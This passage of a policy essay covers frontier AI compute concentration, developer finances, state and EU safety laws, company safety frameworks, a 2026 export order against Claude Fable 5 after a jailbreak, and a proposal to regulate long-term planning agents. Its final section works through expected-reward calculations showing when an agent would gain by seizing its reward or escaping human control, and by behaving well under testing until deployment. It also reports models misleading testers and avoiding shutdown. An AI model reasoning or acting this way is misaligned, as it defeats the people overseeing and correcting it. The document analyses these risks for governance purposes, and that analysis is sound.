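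Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners, and their share has been falling. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates what their developers can use. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but closing the gap would take millions.

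Scores on the same index differ greatly between layers. The figures below are calculated from Epoch AI's estimates. Most are minimums, because they count only the companies whose shares are known. The ownership score is calculated as if Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle held equal amounts, which gives the lowest possible score.

| Layer at the end of 2025 | Largest holder | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold, worldwide | Nvidia, about 65% | At least 4,200 |
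| AI chips owned, worldwide | Google, about 25% | At least 1,150 |
| Compute used, five developers only | OpenAI, 28% | About 2,220 |
| Compute used, worldwide | OpenAI, about 11% | At least 325 |

So concentration is highest among the companies that sell the chips, and of those companies only Google makes any of the agents in the previous section.

Companies that own computing power lease it to AI developers through many overlapping deals, and Google supplies three of its four main American rivals. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist data-centre company, and has also signed with Google and Amazon. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. Meta owns more chips than OpenAI rents, but it also signed large deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025.

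In the oddest of these deals, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's two Memphis data centres, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX is expanding the second site and also rents capacity to Google, so it can earn money from AI whether or not many people choose Grok.

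Renting also makes it less clear which compute a company "uses". When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, OpenAI doesn't control those machines and can't switch them to research. Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total, although they might raise it by as much as a quarter. It counts the equivalent machines for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them. The two companies' rows in the first table are therefore not strictly comparable.

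### Spending and revenue

Anthropic has been closing the gap with OpenAI in compute spending, which has been growing fourfold each year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

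Anthropic also spent a larger share of its revenue on compute in the third quarter (58%) than in the second (48%), according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* attributes the increase to a shortage of capacity. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but customers wanted more than it had, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. If one of the two richest buyers could not get enough chips on ordinary terms, a newcomer will probably struggle to do so.

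The revenue figures come from the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion and a net loss of $23.291 billion, both unaudited. The operating loss was much smaller, at $567 million, and included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Most of the net loss for the first nine months of the year came from changes in the accounting value of convertible debt and derivatives, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026). Revenue grew 47% in the quarter, down from 144% in the previous one.

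Anthropic has also signed purchase and lease contracts worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion falls due within a year, and the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The contracts show the tangle of leases in dollars:

- Broadcom: about $161 billion, for equipment leases
- Google: about $121 billion
- SpaceX: up to $120.5 billion
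- Amazon: about $110 billion

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. It filed confidentially in June for a listing that may come in 2027, so the available figures are press reports of its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion in August, against a reported $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. It also warns that the two companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only its share.

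Epoch AI estimates that sales through cloud companies made up 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue from running models in 2025. If the proportion was similar this summer, Anthropic's revenue would still have been around $50 billion without those sales. So Anthropic probably did lead in August, though by less than the accounting suggested. But OpenAI's revenue was also growing fast, and a comparison four months old may no longer hold.

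Other developers earn far less from AI than OpenAI and Anthropic. You and Bye cite an estimate of $175 billion a year for the entire generative AI market in June, and conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the frontier part. Other companies that only develop models, such as Mistral, each had a revenue run rate below $1 billion in the latest figures they found. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Some of the six, such as Alibaba, are giants that can fund model development from their other businesses, so low AI revenue doesn't mean they are about to run out of money.

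### How far apart the models are

The leading American companies are close in capability. In November, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within four points of each other on the Artificial Analysis index. As thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting. One setting down, the leaders tie at 62. On most of the charts OpenAI published, its models also reach a given score for much less money.

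It is hard to say how often the lead changes hands, because which company leads depends on the test, the setting, whether price counts and when each company releases its models. Anthropic and OpenAI released their current flagships eight days apart. In May, Epoch AI judged Google to be behind the other two in agentic coding, but by November Google was within a few points of them on this broader index. The next release could plausibly end a lead of this kind.

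How models rank on capability may not matter much to a customer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even Fable and Astra, which have the top scores on Epoch AI's general capability index.

The gap to the followers is larger and easier to measure in months. In cyber capabilities, the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. For overall capability, Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Developers themselves claim smaller gaps. Moonshot's promise about Kimi K3 would put it only about a month behind Fable 5, though a launch announcement is weak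 evidence for that.

### What a lag of months means in hours of work

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much a half-year lag matters for long tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary, the original chart showed the length of task that frontier models could complete doubling every four months. At that rate, a model six or seven months behind the leader would have a horizon about a third as long. If the leader could complete a task that takes a person 12 hours, the follower could complete one that takes a person about four hours. This assumes that the lag on long tasks is similar to the lag in cyber capabilities, which may not be true.

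The individual measurements are too imprecise to test the assumption. One February 2026 model has an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three doublings, or over a year of progress at the old rate. If the trend continued from 12 hours, it would reach about 48 hours by October, far beyond what METR's old tasks could measure.

Kinniment and colleagues published an update on 20 November in response to this problem. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially on the enlarged set of tasks, though work that needs judgement lagged behind coding. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations, but said that a fuller understanding needs much more work. So the trend in checkable work seems to have continued on the new set of tasks, and it would be unwise to rank companies by horizons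 a few hours apart.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together. METR's curve is based on the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

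A follower crossing the easy stretch can seem to be catching up fast when its ability has improved little. The strongest current agents are past that stretch. If Fithian's curve holds for longer tasks, a horizon three times as long at their level reflects a real difference in ability.

None of this shows how the companies compare on their own work. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google but hardly any from Anthropic, because Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic is therefore the hardest developer to check against its rivals, though it makes the strongest claims about long-running agents.

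### A closed group or a narrow lead

These figures support two readings of the industry. One is that a few companies are increasing their lead because compute produces better models, which bring in revenue that buys more compute. The other is that the leaders stay only a few months ahead of developers with far fewer resources.

Growth in computing power favours the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, which gives them about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The quadrupling may well stop. Building a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, and Epoch AI expected the five largest owners' capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of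 2026. But a company trying to join the leaders would face the same prices with much less revenue.

The record of capability so far favours the second. The October estimate puts open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber, close to the seven-month average lag for Chinese models since 2023. If compute alone decided the matter, companies with about 5% of the world's chips should be falling further behind every year. The two estimates measure different things, so they cannot prove that the lag has held steady, but they are evidence that it has not yet become very long.

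AI that speeds up its own development could change this. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic, with access to staff and internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, though it called that share very uncertain.

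If the leader is moving twice as fast as before, a follower six months behind is missing what used to be a year's progress. The gap in ability could double while the lag in months stayed the same. The companies with the best models would also have the best tools for building the next ones. In a survey OpenAI ran of its own researchers, the median respondent would have traded 30% of their team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months.

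This is the best argument for a closed group, but the evidence for it is limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The remaining evidence could be interpreted in several ways. METR also noted that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, either of which would exaggerate the acceleration. Followers can also use AI to develop AI, though with models about half a year older.

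METR's estimate also included unreleased models. A lag measured between public models excludes those that leading developers use only internally, so the best downloadable model is probably more than six or seven months behind the best model in existence.

Even if the models converge, compute still limits how many agents a company can run at once. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at the same time, or billions if they ran on efficient open models. A Chinese developer that matched an American model six months later could still run far fewer copies of it.

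The narrow-lead reading is therefore more accurate about access to a capability, and the closed-group reading about who has it first and can use it on a large scale. Someone with a few servers can already download a model with roughly the cyber skills that only closed models had last spring. A rule covering only the five American developers would have applied to the strongest version of those skills when it appeared, but about half a year later GLM-5.3 would have put such skills outside the rule's reach.

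## The case for placing responsibility on the companies that train frontier models

Some people would place the main responsibility for safety on the companies that train frontier models, partly because there are so few of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the United States at five to ten. A government can watch ten companies far more easily than it can watch everyone who uses their models. Caputo (2025) argues that large training runs need so much hardware that regulators can see who is preparing one, and that the companies preparing them can best afford to comply.

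The developer also knows things about the model that nobody further down the supply chain can find out. If training has left a model with a tendency to deceive the people it works for, an insurer that bought a claims agent built on it has little chance of noticing, and couldn't retrain the model if it did. The developer chose the training methods and ran the tests. It also decides when to release the model and, if the weights are closed, can withdraw it.

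Some risks arise before a model has any customers, so a rule that takes effect at sale comes too late to address them. Developers use unreleased models to write code, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 on the Bun port, and to help build the next model. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a badly behaved model could be put to work on the developer's security monitoring or on training its successors, where one fault could spread to everything the company makes.

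### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to a company because of what kind of company it is. The usual alternatives are to regulate models that meet some technical test or to regulate particular uses.

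Their example of a model test is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. No research shows that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. The bill's supporters meant that number as a rough stand-in for the generation after GPT-4. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending longer on them, and o1-mini, a smaller version that almost certainly fell below the threshold but still beat many frontier models at coding.

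Counting the operations is also difficult. The law needs to specify whether the count includes work lost when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether it includes the computing used to generate artificial training data. It also needs to specify whether it covers a successor that needs only a fraction of the computing power because a covered model discovered a more efficient design.

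The threshold of 10^26 operations also becomes easier to cross every year. One H100 chip performs perhaps 400 trillion operations a second during training, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which costs about $140 million at $2 an hour. OpenAI's estimated fleet of chips at the end of 2025 could have done this in less than two days.

A law could instead apply once a model shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject this for now, because a company could then avoid regulation by not looking for such abilities, and the public depends on the companies to look.

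They do not favour regulating uses either. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required businesses to produce risk plans and impact assessments if their AI made decisions affecting access to jobs, loans or insurance. It defined a decision so broadly that a firm advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment of the site's algorithm. The burden would have fallen on thousands of firms that know little about how the models work.

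So they propose a spending test. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past year, or plans to this year. They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

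A rule about the company can cover risks that a rule about a model can't, such as careless handling of a secret training method or an employee who sabotages internal systems. It can also cover risks from combining models. If a developer connects a capable agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology to a model that has the knowledge but little skill at acting on it, tests of either model alone would miss the resulting risk.

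Regulating the whole company matters for long-horizon agents because a regulator could then examine the harness as well as the model. At SpaceX, it could examine both Grok and Cursor.

One of two objections Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. But courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and so few companies train frontier models that the split would be obvious.

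The other objection is that dangerous abilities will spread to companies below the threshold. The paper's writers concede that they have no very good answer to this, though they think frontier companies would still need rules of their own. They treat the problem as one for the future, but in cybersecurity it looks closer, because the best downloadable model is only six or seven months behind the frontier. A spending test might well cover the Chinese company that trained that model, but an American regulator could do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

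The $1 billion figure, if applied to compute spending alone, would have missed Anthropic in 2023, when the company spent $433 million on compute and was already close to the frontier.

### What the law requires now

By August 2026, three American states had enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). California was first with SB 53, New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois has SB 315. The European Union has had rules for general-purpose models since August 2025.

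The California and New York laws mix the two approaches. They apply to companies that train a large enough model, but many of the duties they impose concern how the company runs itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a mix could be a sensible intermediate step.

| Law | Companies covered | Threshold | Main duties | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | 10^26 operations; "large" means over $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it; all publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes |
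| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same two groups, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | Close to California's, but with incident reports within 72 hours | Probably |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Companies that put such models on the EU market | Heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Technical documents and a summary of training data for most; testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the heavier group | Partly |

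California deals with internal use most directly. According to Mayer Brown (2025), large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of internal-use risk, normally every three months, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, counts harm as catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that broke into one company's servers would usually fall well short of that threshold.

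New York's amended law follows California's closely, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives its scope as models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. That wording seems to cover a model that a company uses only internally. The EU's duties generally apply to models on the market. Providers of those models must also consider risks during development, but a model that never leaves the company may not be covered at all.

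The laws also differ in who sees the results. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California makes companies publish most of their information, while the EU has them report to regulators. Publication lets outside researchers check the claims, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that companies may redact trade secrets and security details from their frameworks. New York is giving its financial regulator the power to write further rules through a new office, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). This is a step towards supervising AI companies the way states supervise banks.

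Both states largely let companies set their own safety standards. ARI complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's practices to be adequate to the risk. That seems fair for the American laws, but the EU does require companies to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. The states' fines are also small. New York's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

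### Whether Congress will override the states

As of early December, no federal statute has displaced these state laws. The technology industry wants one because it prefers a single national rule. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover.

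On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would leave in force state laws that protect people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text isn't out yet. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build new AI with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, so Trahan may go ahead without him.

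The bill would still need President Trump's signature or a congressional override of his veto, and his administration has opposed state rules of this kind. In February it called a Utah bill with the same 10^26 threshold "unfixable", and that bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so for now the companies have to prepare for New York's law to take effect in January.

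### What the companies have promised

Developers wrote safety rules for themselves long before these laws. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 2023. Its central promise was to stop training more capable models if the company's safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. The policy now relies on published safety goals (Frontier Safety Roadmaps) and regular Risk Reports. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer commits to pausing.

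The reasoning behind this condition is that a careful company that pauses alone hands the lead to less careful ones. That may be true, but the condition also weakens the promise to pause as competition increases. The top models from three companies are currently within a few points of one another, so it is hard to see when the condition would be met.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. For self-improvement, High means roughly that the model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a good mid-career research engineer would. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating. An internal committee reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

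This framework makes an exception for competition too. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, provided it says so publicly and judges that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

SB 53 gives promises like these some legal force because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so it could lawfully make the kind of change Anthropic made to its policy in February.

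### Companies that judge their own work

The trouble with placing responsibility on these companies is that the company deciding whether a model is safe also earns money by releasing it. ARI argues that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop it. ARI has a stake in this argument because it campaigns for federal regulation, but anyone can read the changes to Anthropic's policy.

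Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it. In six hours, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), however, the institute couldn't properly test the final version, and OpenAI released it anyway. The fix may have worked, but the public had only OpenAI's word for it, and no law required the company to wait.

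One proposed remedy is to put outside evaluators inside the companies. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. An evaluator who works inside the company can see unreleased models and internal use that a test just before release would miss.

The clearest example so far is METR's stay at Anthropic from August to October, which began before Amodei's essay. But METR was studying how fast the company was improving its models, and had no say over whether to release them. Anthropic's redactions also show that an evaluator who is there by invitation can't insist on publishing everything. Such an evaluator may be reluctant to risk losing the invitation.

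If the law required audits, auditors would not need a company's invitation. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, but it doesn't require audits, and the company decides how much the third parties do. Trahan's new draft would go further on self-improvement. Auditors would still need a standard to measure against, because if the law only requires a company to follow its own framework, an auditor might only confirm that the company followed a weak one.

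The third remedy is the voluntary accord that Trump signed at the White House on 29 September with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, a group that includes all five American frontier developers. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for oversight, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. It could still be useful if it gets the companies to appoint auditors whom a later law can build on, though the signing is little evidence that any audit has taken place.

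### The Fable 5 order

In June 2026, the US government overrode a developer's decision. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable that got past its safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

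The legal basis was export law. The Commerce Department can privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has often used such letters for chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the text of the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

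A bigger difficulty is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who prompts Fable gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code. Under Commerce's own earlier rules, cloud computing was a service outside export controls, and potential access to a technology didn't count as releasing it. The department might reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. According to the law review, this argument would probably fail, because the rules exempt compiled software even though people can reverse-engineer it with effort. The order had a stronger legal basis where it covered employees who handle the weights directly.

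Four House members, two from each party, wrote to the Commerce Department asking for its evidence and criteria (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether the department had skipped a required interagency consultation. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that there had been no such review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). A legal technology company sued on 23 June.

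Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable came back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

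Anthropic maintains that the flaw was minor. Every other model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in that finding. If Anthropic is right, the order removed one source of an ability that anyone could get elsewhere, including from a Chinese developer that no American licence rule could have reached in the same way.

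The episode supports one part of the case for holding developers responsible. The government cut off users worldwide from a model within hours by sending a single letter to one company, which it could not have done if people had already downloaded the model. The episode also shows what can happen when the government has that power but no settled procedure for using it. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with clear and fair rules. By August, ARI was claiming that the administration regularly blocked releases on unspecified criteria.

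The order also did little to restrict internal use. It barred foreign staff from the two models, but American employees could keep using them for any purpose, including building the next ones. Because the order named only those two models, it did not cover their successors. Only the promises Anthropic made to get the order lifted apply to its future models, and those promises are voluntary.

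## The case for controls on advanced planning agents as a kind of system

The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 applied to two named models. A law could instead restrict a kind of system, whoever builds it. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a three-page article in *Science*, is the main proposal of this sort. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists in AI, co-wrote it.

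"Regulating advanced artificial agents" proposes restricting what it calls long-term planning agents. It defines one as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer plan A to plan B when it expects plan A to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The host of the Center for AI Policy Podcast read out this definition in a September 2024 interview with Michael Cohen, the paper's lead writer. "Time horizon" here means how far into the future the agent considers the results of its plans. METR's measure of the same name is based on how long a task would take a person, so a high METR score doesn't by itself make a system a long-term planning agent.

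Cohen accepts that some systems that fit the definition would do enormous good. He worries that nobody knows how to build one that could escape human control but reliably wouldn't. So the article proposes that governments forbid developers to build these agents above a certain level of capability, and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The American state laws on frontier developers mostly require a company to describe its risks, whereas this rule would stop a company from building an agent above that level, however good its safety framework was.

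### The incentive to take control of the reward

The central example is a reinforcement learning agent. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a thought experiment in which a magic box displays an accurate measure of how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent learns which actions raise the number and takes them.

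Two explanations fit everything this agent has seen: its reward may depend on the number on the box, or on whatever number the camera picks up. The agent could test this by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the lens, which would get it a reward of 1. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that no observation can refute the second explanation, because the agent only receives the signal.

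The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gathers information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It also assumes that the agent does not rule out in advance that tampering would benefit it, that experimenting with tampering has no large drawbacks for the agent, and that it has some course of action that could defeat the people in charge.

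A card in front of a camera is harmless, but people would remove it, so the agent has a reason to stop them. Comparing the agent's expected total reward under human control with its expected total if it tries to take control shows how strong that reason is. Suppose the agent receives a reward R between 0 and 1 each day and adds up its rewards over H days. Under human control, the reward averages r a day, allowing for days when people withhold it or switch the agent off. An attempt to take control takes k days without any reward and succeeds with probability p. After a success the agent gets 1 every day, and after a failure it gets nothing.

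Staying under human control: E[R₁ + … + R_H] = r × H

Trying to escape: E[R₁ + … + R_H] = p × (H − k)

Escape has the higher expected reward when p is greater than rH/(H − k), which is only slightly more than r when the horizon is long. The table gives an invented example in which preparation takes 30 days.

| Case | Horizon H | Average reward r | Chance of success p | Stay | Try to escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
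| Starting case | 1,000 days | 0.6 | 0.7 | 600 | 679 |
| Short horizon | 100 days | 0.6 | 0.7 | 60 | 49 |
| Less capable agent | 1,000 days | 0.6 | 0.3 | 600 | 291 |
| People never withhold reward | 1,000 days | 1 | 0.7 | 1,000 | 679 |

Attempting escape gives the agent a higher expected reward only in the starting case, which combines a long horizon, enough capability and a reward that people can withhold. With the other numbers unchanged, the horizon has to exceed 210 days. Giving the agent more reward reduces the advantage of escape but doesn't always remove it. If the agent averages 0.95 a day and its chance of success is 0.99, the expected reward is 960 for attempting escape and 950 for not attempting it.

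The conflict would continue even if the agent succeeded. Cohen argues that the agent would then gain most by reducing the chance that anyone ever interrupts its reward. That chance never reaches zero, and the agent can always reduce it a little by using more energy. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* concludes that such an agent would outcompete people for energy until they had none left for growing food. This step takes the argument from a tampered camera to human extinction, and it relies on the strongest assumptions about capability.

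Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general. An agent with some other long-term goal can make the same comparison, using progress towards its goal instead of reward. If people might stop the work or change the goal, the agent can make more progress by preventing them from doing so.

An engineer can also try to remove one of the premises. Cohen's own design, Boxed Myopic AI, does this by shortening the agent's horizon. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and counts only the reward it gets during the current episode. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, so anything the agent causes outside the room comes too late to affect that reward. Cohen says people could build this, but a sealed agent can't interact quickly with the rest of the economy, which makes it a poor substitute for the agents that companies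 now sell.

### Why testing may fail

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a problem with testing whether a system would escape control. The tester has to give the system an opportunity to escape. If the opportunity is real, the system might take it and succeed. If it is fake, a capable system might notice and behave well until someone deploys it.

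In the invented example, the agent could gain more by behaving well at first. Suppose it has a 0.3 chance of success today but expects that to rise to 0.7 after 300 days. If it tries now, it can expect a total of 291. If it behaves for 300 days, during which it would look exactly like a safe agent, it collects 180 and can then expect another 469 from trying. That total of 649 is more than the 600 it would get by staying under control for good.

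Cohen warns researchers that years of papers could show a method of tricking agents working on every available system, and the method could still fail on the first agent able to see through it. Bengio says something like this has already begun. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he compares today's models to drivers who slow down only where they know the speed detectors are.

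This is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to give up on tests, since a failed one is still informative. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, experimenters had caught models misleading people and trying to avoid shutdown by mid-2025, though nearly always in contrived situations. Cohen and colleagues' claim is about much more capable agents, so these results can't settle it.

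### How a regulator could recognise one

The proposal relies on proxies because the controls are meant to apply before an agent behaves badly. A regulator would list the abilities an agent needs to escape control, then estimate what resources and training would produce them. Under the article's rule, which Osogami quotes, a system would count as "dangerously capable" if its developer used enough resources that it might have those abilities. Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and production controls to stop anyone building such agents unlawfully.

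Training compute is the obvious proxy, but nobody has a good estimate of where to set the limit. In the interview, Cohen suggested the safe limit might be 10 to the "20 something" operations, or perhaps 10 to the "30 something". That range runs from a limit that would cover most language models to one that would cover no existing model.

The amount of compute used in training also doesn't show whether a system plans. Cohen would exempt models that purely imitate people, because he expects a better imitator to act more like a person and no more competently than one. A regulator would therefore need to know what the developer rewarded in training, how long a stretch of activity each reward covered, and how much of the training used reward at all. The developer's records contain all of this information, but an outsider can't work it out from the finished product.

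In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, starts from the same fear but proposes a different test. Osogami agrees that training compute predicts the abilities of ordinary language models fairly well. But an agent can gain much of its planning ability after training, by searching through possible actions while it works, so a limit on training compute would miss a modest model that searches extensively.

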